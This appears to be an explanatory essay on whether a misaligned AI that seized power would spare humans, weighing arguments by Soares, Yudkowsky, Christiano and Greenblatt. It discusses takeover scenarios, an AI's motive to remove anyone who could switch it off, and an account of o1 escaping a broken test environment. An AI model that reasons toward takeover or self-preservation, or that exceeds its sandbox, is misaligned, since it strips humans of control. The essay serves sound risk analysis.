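# Would a misaligned AI that took over spare humans? The case for and against near-certain extinction

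## What is being asked when people ask whether AI would kill everyone?

Writers on AI risk use "AI takeover" to mean that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human civilisation without human consent. Misaligned systems are ones whose aims go seriously against what their developers intended. Writers who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree sharply about what would happen to people afterwards. Some think every human would almost certainly die. Others think an AI might keep a little concern for humans, and that this would be enough because the AI would give up very little by sparing them.

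The best-known statement of the first view is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task, everyone will die. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objected that nobody has settled how hard it is to give such a system the right aims, whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, or what will happen in the world before anyone builds it. All three questions bear on whether a takeover happens. A separate dispute is about what would happen to people after a takeover.

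### How the argument developed

This dispute has produced few formal papers. Most of it took place in blog posts and their comments, largely on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared.

Soares (2022), *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, discussed the hope that an AI might spare humans as its side of a bargain. Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, was a short question-and-answer post about an AI with no concern for humans. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied with a long critical comment, and the two continued the argument. Christiano wrote that he had not thought about the matter much, and Soares said the same of himself.

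The argument resumed in September 2024 with *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024), which MIRI (2024) posted on its blog on 23 September. Later that month David Matolcsi, a LessWrong contributor, answered Soares's 2022 post with *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). Matolcsi traced the idea in the title to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

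The book followed a year later, with a release date of 16 September 2025 according to Astral Codex Ten. In the same month Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave numerical estimates on the question in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He first wrote the notes to explain why he thought extinction was much more likely than someone else did. Readers mostly know them as a case against near-certain extinction, which he does call implausible. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* credits the notes with starting a lot of interesting discussion.

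### Four questions in one

People often ask about "AI doom" as if it were a single event. It covers at least four questions:

1. Do misaligned AIs take over?
2. Do a large share of the people alive at the time die?
3. Does every human die?
4. Do humans lose their say over the future, even if they stay alive?

A yes to the first question nearly settles the fourth. If AIs hold effectively all power, any humans who survive no longer decide what happens, which writers on the subject call disempowerment. A takeover therefore leads to either extinction or disempowerment, and the dispute is about how likely each one is. Mass death could occur with either outcome. A plague that an AI released to win might kill five billion people and leave three billion disempowered, in which case the answer to the second question would be yes and the answer to the third would be no.

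The first question is also narrower than it sounds. Greenblatt's definition of "takeover" excludes cases where AIs get their power by paying humans for it and then largely keep their side of the deal. It also excludes cases where the AIs answer to some group of humans, such as a general who conquers the world with obedient machines, and cases where digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of the power. In all of these cases, some humans, or minds descended from them, still have something to bargain with. The question therefore covers only cases where people have no leverage and depend on whatever reasons the AI has for keeping them.

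Loose vocabulary causes confusion here. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* had supposed that nearly everyone in the field expected extinction from a misaligned AI, learned from the comments that this was wrong, and asked whether "P(doom)" meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general. The term has no agreed definition. One definition, in the essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, is the odds of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone", which combines extinction and disempowerment in a single number. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply "omnicidal" to events that kill all *or almost all* humans. That category is sensible for people trying to prevent such events, but it doesn't distinguish extinction from a catastrophe with a few million survivors.

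Soares accepts that the distinction matters. In the 2023 comments, he agreed that he should not write that humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He added that he does mean death and thinks the confined future is improbable.

### Probabilities that assume a takeover

Estimates in this debate are mostly conditional probabilities: the chance of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a takeover and a 25% chance of extinction if there is one. Picture a hundred possible futures. Twenty contain a takeover, and in five of those twenty everyone dies. In symbols, with the bar read as "given",

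P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The forecaster can truthfully report 5% or 25%, depending on the question. In fifteen more of the hundred futures, humans survive the takeover but hold no power.

A second forecaster might think a takeover only 5% likely but be sure that it would kill everyone. This person also arrives at 5%, despite disagreeing completely with the first about whether a victorious AI would spare anyone. We can therefore infer very little about the second factor from a low overall number, but a lot from a very high one. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If we read that as a forecast of extinction through takeover, both factors must be at least 99.5%, because neither can exceed 100%. Anyone who holds this view must be almost certain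 both that an AI would win and that it would then spare nobody.

Estimates can also differ in whether they give the chance of extinction or the *expected* share of people killed. The expected share is the average share who die across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A coin flip between nobody dying and everybody dying gives an expected share of one half, and so does the certain death of half the population, but only the coin flip carries any risk of extinction. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at roughly 25% and the expected share of people killed at roughly 50%. Christiano's 2023 comment gives a 50% chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths. That 50% and Greenblatt's measure different things, though they may reflect some agreement.

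### What counts as dying

The question requires a definition of death because an AI able to take over the world might also be able to do things to people that fall between killing them and leaving them alone. It might upload them, which means scanning their brains in enough detail to run working digital copies. Or it might alter their brains so that they want different things.

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt uses consent to decide whether uploading or rewriting a person counts as death. Uploading doesn't count if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, but it does if they would object on reflection, even if only to what happens to the copy afterwards. Rewriting counts if the AI does it without informed consent and the victim either would consider the change about as bad as dying or becomes an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's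 brain to approve of it, which could count as killing everyone even if they all remained healthy and contented.

He defines extinction as the death, in the sense just given, of every human in this universe, caused by the takeover and occurring within 300 years of it. He does not count it as extinction if humans choose, with full information, to end their own line or to change themselves into something very inhuman. He sets aside the possibility that the AI later creates simulated people with no causal connection to anyone now living. He also notes that some fates other than death are as bad or worse, so his figures for deaths do not include all the harm.

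Greenblatt's 300-year limit gives odd results in some cases. If an AI harmed nobody but prevented all further births, the last human would die of old age after a century or so, and the takeover would count as causing extinction. Yet one commenter under Soares's 2023 post, who estimated how likely an AI would be to kill everyone, expressly did not count it as killing if people lived normal lifespans and human civilisation then stopped. If an AI maintained a human reserve for four centuries and then eliminated it, Greenblatt's definition would not count this as extinction, even though the people in the reserve would be wiped out.

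Soares draws the line differently. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes an AI that wipes out humanity but saves scans of human brains in case it later meets aliens willing to buy them. Soares allows that kindly aliens might then give the revived humans a small place to live, but he still describes this as humans getting killed. In the 2023 comments, he also declined to count it as survival if an AI that cared about something vaguely human replaced humanity with an improved imitation. Greenblatt would judge the stored scans by whether the people concerned would, on reflection, be fine with that outcome, and many might well prefer revival among aliens to nothing.

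The gap between "almost certainly everyone" and "one chance in four" is therefore partly, but probably not mostly, a disagreement over words. Greenblatt thinks a slightly caring AI could well keep people alive in their own bodies, if only in a shelter on a ruined Earth. Those people would be alive by any definition, but Soares thinks that outcome is unlikely.

### Two ideas that the debate assumes

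Two older ideas run through the arguments on both sides. Their names, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. The stock example, which Soares also uses, is a superintelligence that wants above all to fill the universe with paperclips. It might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still have no wish to act on it, just as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. The thesis is meant to counter the natural hope that any mind clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough to see that it should not kill people.

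A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that the thesis describes only which minds are *possible*. Inferring which minds are *likely* takes a further assumption, for instance that AI developers are in effect drawing at random from all possible minds. The commenter thought this unrealistic because developers are deliberately trying to copy human minds. Another commenter replied that developers grow these systems rather than build them, using a training process they only partly understand, so their intentions are a poor guide to the result. Both points seem right. The thesis refutes the argument that a superintelligence must be kind because it is intelligent, but it does not support the claim that a superintelligence will have no kindness at all. That claim needs a separate argument based on how training works.

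Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. In an example Kraus takes from Yudkowsky and Soares, any successful chess engine will protect its queen because keeping the queen reliably helps it win, without anyone having to program it to value queens. Outside chess, the things that help with nearly any goal include energy, raw materials, computing power and the agent's own continued operation. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems could both use another power station, and both have a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch them off.

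This idea also has a limit, because an agent may not do something useful to it if doing so would harm its other aims. Most people would be slightly richer if they stole from their neighbours' gardens, but most don't, because they care about other things too. If an AI wanted nothing that conflicted with taking the last of the Earth's resources, it would presumably take them. If it did want something that conflicted, the outcome would depend on how much it wanted that thing and how much it would have to give up for it.

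The two ideas together explain how an AI could kill everyone without hating anyone. It would only have to be indifferent, placing no value, positive or negative, on what happens to humans. The leading figures on the two sides are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest. Greenblatt accepts that if all-powerful AIs had neither a motive of their own nor an outside incentive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Soares wrote several times in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that his post was only about a truly indifferent AI, and that the case for expecting indifference has to come from elsewhere. Christiano doubts that this case can be made with much confidence. He thinks an AI that does not care at all is possible, but a less likely cause of human extinction than war between AI systems, killing during the takeover,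 or an AI with a particular preference that conflicts with human survival.

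## Why would an AI that is indifferent to humans kill them?

An indifferent AI would kill humans only because of its other goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives three reasons it might do so. Living things contain energy that the AI could use, an AI that harvested the Sun would leave the Earth in the dark, and humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. Christiano and Greenblatt put more weight on the damage that very fast industrial growth would do to the planet, which Soares's post leaves out.

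### Energy, sunlight and waste heat

Plants and animals store energy that an AI could release by burning them. Soares recalled, while warning that he hadn't checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. If so, burning all life on Earth would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and it could do this only once. Even that small head start would matter to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach as the universe expands. If it cared about nothing except its own project, it would burn the forests as long as they yielded more energy than it spent collecting them.

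The Sun is a much larger resource. A civilisation that wanted most of its output would surround it with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. One reader doubted that there was enough material. Another replied that the inner planets other than Earth, spread into a shell a metre thick, would cover the Sun's surface several times over. Unless the AI left a gap in the shell or supplied light some other way, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI never attacked anyone.

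Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation matter much more than the Dyson sphere and are easier to believe in. He calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison. He doesn't spell out his reasons, but an AI would have to build up industry on Earth before it could take other planets apart, and that industry could ruin the human habitat long before a Dyson sphere blocked the sunlight. It would also require only much more of what factories already do, rather than technology that sounds like science fiction. Greenblatt has the same general picture in the Redwood Research notes, where his examples are boiling the oceans, breaking up the biosphere for energy and materials, killing people who get mildly in the way, and dismantling the Earth itself.

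If machines' energy use kept growing for long enough, their waste heat would boil the oceans. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A planet can shed heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only by getting hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated that if a civilisation's energy use grew by about 1% a year, its planet would stop being habitable within roughly a thousand years, whatever the source of the energy. Over a thousand years, that growth would multiply energy use by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Humans now use some 18 trillion watts, and 21,000 times that is more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

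An AI-run economy that doubled its energy use every year would increase it by the same factor in under fifteen years, rather than a thousand. Nobody knows whether such an economy could grow that fast. An AI would have some reason to stop before the oceans boiled, because its machines would need cooling, but a temperature that suited the machines might well be too hot for people to survive.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a less spectacular version, in which robots gradually become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In one region after another, land earns more under solar panels than under crops. Pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. Humans protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of the world giving up on farming, most of the remaining humans have died of hunger or other side effects, though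 nobody set out to kill them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites as a precedent the mass extinction of other species that humans are now causing without intending to.

In all of these cases, people survive only if the AI does something extra, such as slowing down, moving its factories or building shelters. This effort might be very small, but an indifferent AI has no reason to make it.

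### The risk of a rival

Soares's other argument is that humans might build a second superintelligence that could seriously oppose the first. Humans alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but they would just have shown that they could make one. Soares thinks the AI would find killing humans easier than building all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they made next, or monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt while they tried to evade detection.

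The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the monitoring would take few resources. Several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what those people's bodies use, and the guards would be copies of machines that the AI society already had everywhere. Christiano made a similar estimate. Another commenter suggested that the AI could destroy human technology, since eight billion people without tools would not build a superintelligence any time soon, but conceded that most of those people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway.

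Shulman is probably right about a mature AI civilisation. An AI has more reason to fear a rival early on, when it has few robots and humans still run chip factories. But even if guarding humans took few resources, an indifferent AI wouldn't necessarily do it. It would compare the resources needed to guard people indefinitely with those needed to kill them once, and would have no reason to prefer guarding if killing took fewer.

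### Cows, horses and the size of the solar system

People often object that humans dominate the Earth and still keep plenty of animals. Soares answers that we keep cows because we don't yet know how to turn the material in a cow into something more useful than a cow. If factories learn to grow meat cheaply, he expects the number of cows to fall sharply, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car. Most of the horses left exist because some people like horses. Soares agrees that an AI that liked having humans around in the same way would not kill them, but such an AI would not be indifferent.

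*AGI will not make labor worthless* rejects the comparison with horses, arguing that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise, trade with them and become more productive. The essay considers an economy in which humans own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things other humans make, and it may be right about that case. After a takeover, however, humans would own only what the AIs chose to leave them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests invasive species as a better comparison. AI developers explicitly design their systems to do what humans do, and a newcomer that takes over an existing niche doesn't need the previous occupant, whereas a predator needs its prey to survive.

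Another common objection is that space is enormous, so an AI could leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids. Soares points out that the AI could take both, as long as the Earth's resources were worth more than the effort of collecting them. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on the Sun makes the same point about wealth in general, arguing that being able to afford a gift doesn't make someone want to give it. The AI's industry would also start on Earth, so in the early years asteroids would be less convenient to mine.

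### Would an easygoing AI stop early?

These arguments assume that the AI would keep seeking more resources. Yudkowsky argues that commercial incentives work against building superintelligences that would each use only a few gigawatts. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. AI companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he argues that training a system to solve problems that hard also trains it to be tenacious.

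Yudkowsky's main example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, evaluators asked it to break into some software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug in the test had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the surrounding network, found that a second mistake gave it access to the program that controlled the test machines, and started a fresh copy of the software with an instruction to print the string. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice errors, go back and try other routes. Yudkowsky compares it with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything, because that is how a general search for winning positions behaves. He says programmers could write a version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning, but it would be no simpler.

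A commenter gave HexHex as a counterexample. This program learned the board game Hex with winning as its only reward, and once it has a certain win, it often takes a roundabout route to it. Its developers tried penalising long games, but this either changed nothing or made it play worse. So a simple training process can produce a system that competes hard until its goal is secure and then pursues it less efficiently.

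This objection to the chess comparison seems fair, but it helps only if the AI's goals can be completed. Yudkowsky expects that an AI with a hundred messy goals would probably have at least one that more energy could always advance slightly, and that one such goal would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's energy. He adds that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hardworking one to do its work. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) cites an opposing argument by Gans that a paperclip maximiser might refrain from seizing everything because it could not control the AIs it sent to do so. The o1 episode doesn't settle this, because persistence within a task doesn't show that an AI would want unlimited energy.

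Greenblatt adds that if several AIs hold power and some of them want fast growth, it will happen unless the AIs agree to limit it or the others fight to stop it. He also thinks that even AIs with no interest in fast growth might kill humans as a side effect of whatever else they did. Easygoing AIs therefore make only a small difference to his estimate.

### Why gains from trade do not protect the weaker party

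A more sophisticated hope rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made the principle famous, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
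|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, and Sylvania spends 30 and 20. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with the same meal as before, but Freedonia has worked 1 hour less and Sylvania 5 hours less.

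Both countries gain from the trade because they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. In the time each country needs to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up 0.25 fewer buns than if it made the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets half a bun more than it could have made in the same time.

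But trade saves Freedonia only one hour in 26. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's land for nothing, and the land would save it two hours, it would do better to take the land than to trade. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it compares trade only with not trading, not with conquest.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with a wider gap in ability. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one. A person making a hundred videos a day would use a million joules, enough for the AI to make 50,000. A day's trade with that person would save the AI only 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. Even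 if a failed theft ended the day's trading, the AI could expect to gain by stealing if its chance of success were above about one in a thousand. The post puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, apparently because it doesn't count the lost trade.

Ricardo's model assumes that each party owns itself and can refuse to trade, so nobody accepts a deal that leaves them worse off than being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this assumption fails for horses, which could never refuse. The post also corrects Yudkowsky, who wrote that Ricardo's law does not imply that Europeans could become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. According to the post, the law does imply this, but it doesn't imply that trading would make Europeans richer than taking the land, and conquerors sometimes took the labour as well.

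Even without theft, a worker can have a comparative advantage and still starve. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not whether the wages will cover food. The economics writer Noah Smith, who is generally hopeful about human jobs, makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into more computing power, because starving humans to run more AI could then be profitable. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reports this exception and builds a bargaining model to show how much protection people have left when an AI no longer needs them.

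In that model, suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Call its output 1 if it has all the resources. If bargaining breaks down it takes everything, but the conflict costs it a fraction γ of its output, so it ends up with 1 − γ. If it leaves humans a share x of the resources, it ends up with 1 − x. It prefers the deal only if

1 − x > 1 − γ, which means x < γ.

Humans can therefore keep at most a share of resources equal to the fraction of the AI's output they could destroy. To be as well off as before AI, they would need a share of 1/s, where s is the factor by which AI has made resources in human hands more productive. If s is 100, they need 1% of the resources, so they must be able to reduce the AI's output by more than 1%. Mohseni assumes that this gets harder as AI improves, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. People could survive on a much smaller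 share, so being unable to do that much damage would not by itself mean extinction. But if they could do no damage at all, an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave them even the smaller share they need to survive.

Thompson is more optimistic, even about a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. If several superintelligences compete, people can leave the greediest, so each has a reason to take less. If one rules alone and is patient, it has a reason to take only part of what people make, because ruined people will make less later. If it has no long-term stake in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to subsist, so it will have to pay them in advance. On this account, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and humans can neither punish it nor leave. The argument's weak point is that it depends on the AI wanting what people produce.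 Thompson gives the example of an AI that needs zinc owned by humans. If that AI could run the mines more efficiently with its own machines, it would have no reason to look after the miners.

### Is violence worth the trouble?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argued in comments under Yudkowsky's essay that it shows at most that a superintelligence would not necessarily pay humans a high price, not that trade would fail. He pointed out that billionaires pay their workers, and that militarily weak countries trade with strong ones without being invaded. Barnett thinks people usually trade because violence is expensive, and he expects the same of AIs. An AI that wanted to take humans apart for their atoms, which it could easily find elsewhere, would have to overcome their resistance and any laws and norms against it, and other AIs might come to see it as dangerous. He noted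 that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no good reason to.

One commenter answered that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to develop molecular technology that would let it kill everyone while giving up almost nothing. Another said that the benefits were not trivial, because extra energy early on would let the AI send out more probes sooner and reach more stars. Barnett doubted that the AI would give up nothing at all, and said that killing people would not be worthwhile if it gave up more than it gained.

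Barnett's argument is strongest before a takeover, when humans still have armies, courts and something to sell. Afterwards, resistance and human law would matter very little. Other AIs' opinions could still matter, but only if several AIs had real power and cared how the others treated the weak. Barnett also considers what an AI would lose by attacking people, but industrial by-products could kill people without an attack. If factories made the air unbreathable, resistance would hinder the AI only if people could stop the factories. Mohseni cites Barnett for the view that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. That is true of deliberate harm, but such an AI would also have less reason to avoid harming them by accident.

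Many people who reject near-certain extinction still accept Soares's argument as a claim about indifferent AI. Soares thought Christiano had accepted it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, disliked Yudkowsky's essay and wished its title had made clear that it was only about trade. He still thought the essay made a vaguely reasonable case that superintelligences would want enough resources to be a big problem for people. But he thinks they are likely to leave some humans alive for reasons unrelated to trade.

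Soares and Christiano still disagree about whether an AI would be indifferent. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as giving it the right aims. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

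## How little would an AI have to care in order to spare humans?

Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI could spare humanity by giving up between a billionth and a trillionth of its reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to. An AI has the "slight care" their argument requires if it would give up about that much for people. Their estimate of the fraction holds up fairly well. It is harder to say whether an AI with a little concern for humans would give up that much, because a billionth of the reachable universe still contains a very large number of stars.

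### Sunlight, food and lost galaxies

Sunlight is the easiest cost to work out. The Earth catches a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time the light has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's output.

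Keeping people alive takes much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a figure Yudkowsky himself uses. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, 500 trillion times as much. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, but even if each unit of food energy required a thousand units of sunlight, feeding everyone would take two trillionths of the Sun's output.

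Delay is a bigger cost, because galaxies keep slipping out of reach as the universe expands. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume that slips away each year is about three times the fraction of the radius:

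3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion of the total.

Christiano got a similar answer in 2013 with a rougher argument, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste. The universe has lasted about ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy much more than one part in ten billion of its value each year. Astronomers' observations of how the universe is expanding and how fast it is burning through its fuel seem to fit this estimate.

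The sunlight that reaches the Earth would matter little to an AI compared with delay. If an AI needed ten years of the Sun's full output to launch its probes, doing without the Earth's share would delay the launch by about a seventh of a second.

Ord's figures are for travel at the speed of light. Probes travelling at a tenth of that speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the proportion lost to delay is about the same at any speed above 2% of light speed. Ord also assumes that dark energy, the unknown energy behind the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. He warns that these limits may not apply if the expansion doesn't keep accelerating.

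### How long would sparing people take?

We can use astronomy to estimate how much an AI would lose for each month it delayed its expansion, but not how many months it would need to spare humans. Greenblatt imagines an AI that builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters. It then holds back anything that would kill people while it moves them in, and afterwards finishes its expansion, which could include boiling the oceans. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

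Preserving the Earth would delay the AI longer because it would have to do more of its early building in space. One reader suspected that this could matter a lot, since delays from starting on the Moon and Mercury would be hard to avoid. Greenblatt guessed that the delay would be less than three years, and probably less than one. To preserve people as uploads, the AI would only have to scan them before its industry killed them. In the Redwood Research notes, he estimates that this would take perhaps a trillionth of resources, which at Ord's rate is equivalent to a delay of just under two days.

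| What the AI preserves | Delay, on Greenblatt's guesses | Share of reachable resources, at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth as a place to live | Probably under a year, at most three | Under 1 in 5 billion, at most 3 in 5 billion |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Under 1 in 60 billion, very likely under 1 in 5 billion |
| Uploads only | About two days | About 1 in a trillion |

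The gap between shelters and uploads may be smaller than this. Greenblatt has also said that keeping people physically alive might take between one and a thousand times the resources of uploading them, since in both cases the AI would lose most of those resources to the time spent rounding people up. Upkeep afterwards would be negligible. If the AI gave humans a whole star a few decades later, it would still have at least 10²¹ others.

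Nobody has modelled these delays in any detail. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that people who share MIRI's picture of AI development, which he finds implausible, should expect a delay of hours or days, because everything happens faster in that picture. So people who expect the most explosive growth should also expect the AI to lose the least by sparing humans.

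At Ord's rate, a five-year delay would lose a billionth of reachable resources. Greenblatt's estimate for preserving the Earth could therefore be too low by a factor of five, and the true figure would still be within Christiano's range. A trillionth would be enough for uploads, but taking a month to move people into shelters would lose about seventeen times that much.

Christiano compared these fractions with human spending. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 a year for all of humanity together, and a billionth is $100,000. He thinks most human societies would pay much more than $100 for all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also thinks that when sparing humans takes so few resources, a tiny preference in either direction would outweigh them, so an AI that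 mildly preferred people dead would kill them even if it gained nothing else.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky applied the Earth's fraction of the Sun's light to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would refuse if you asked him for $77, and expects a superintelligence to refuse a request for the Earth's sunlight too.

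One reader replied that an AI would not share Arnault's reason to refuse. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost him over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. The reader thought Arnault probably would spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another reader put his charitable giving at around $100 million. That is about 0.06% of his wealth and more than a million times $77, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right.

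Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that nothing makes you one of those causes. One defender imagined a far-future AI explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, every obsolete AI in the long line between them and itself would want one too. Yudkowsky argued that at $77 a time, Arnault could pay for about 2.2 billion things before he went broke, and that there are vastly more things than that to spend $77 on. If he gave at random, he would almost certainly miss any particular one.

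But humans would stand out among the possible beneficiaries, because they would have built the AI and would be living on the planet where its industry started. It could ignore most of the others for ever without deciding anything about them, but it would have to decide what to do about the people already here. That seems a good answer to the point about numbers, though it doesn't show that the AI would decide in their favour.

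Yudkowsky later explained that the analogy was only about an AI with no interest in people. He asked why the solar system would need to be large if an AI did care about them, since 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. The solar system's size could matter if the AI cared only slightly, because it might then refuse to give up half of its resources but agree to give up half a billionth. The analogy does little to rebut Christiano and Greenblatt, who think the AI might want to spare people.

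### A small share can be a high price

A more serious objection is that an AI could care a little about humans and still give up nothing to spare them. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and they cost the same. You would spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Even if you like some variety, you might buy only your five favourite fruits, and apples are your tenth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's notes gave this example and thought an AI could see humans the same way. It would slightly prefer them to nothing, but there would always be something it would rather do with another galaxy.

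To put this formally, suppose an AI values every galaxy at v and the survival of humanity at h. It can reach N galaxies if it kills everyone, and sparing them costs it a quarter of a galaxy. It spares them only if

v(N − 0.25) + h > vN, which means h > 0.25v.

N has dropped out, so it makes no difference to this AI that a quarter of a galaxy is one part in 60 billion of what it could have. Economists call such an agent's preferences linear, because each extra galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. If a galaxy holds 100 billion stars, sparing humanity means giving up 25 billion stars. (Ord's range for the total number of stars would put the figure between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion.) With eight billion people alive, 25 billion stars is about three per person, so the AI spares humanity only if a living person is worth more to it than the best use it can find for three stars.

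Sparing humans would require an AI to care about them more than people might expect. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes supposed that an AI would slow its industry down to avoid killing people if it counted each human killed as a loss of 1 and each star it used for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. By those values, eight billion deaths are as bad as losing eight million stars. The expansion of the universe carries three galaxies a year out of reach, so it takes about fourteen minutes to lose that many stars. The AI would wait no longer than that, which is far too short a time to put everyone in shelters.

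Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from computing power. If each person needs a hundred times their own weight in equipment to live in minimal comfort, the commenter estimated, an AI could use that matter to do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers would do in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that flesh-and-blood humans had no chance. Yet the matter needed for all of humanity would make an asteroid only about four kilometres across. Whether that is a lot depends on whether the AI considers the absolute amount or the fraction of all the matter available to it.

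Now take an AI that divides its wealth among its concerns in fixed shares. A standard way to write this is to have it maximise

a ln x + (1 − a) ln y, with x + y = W,

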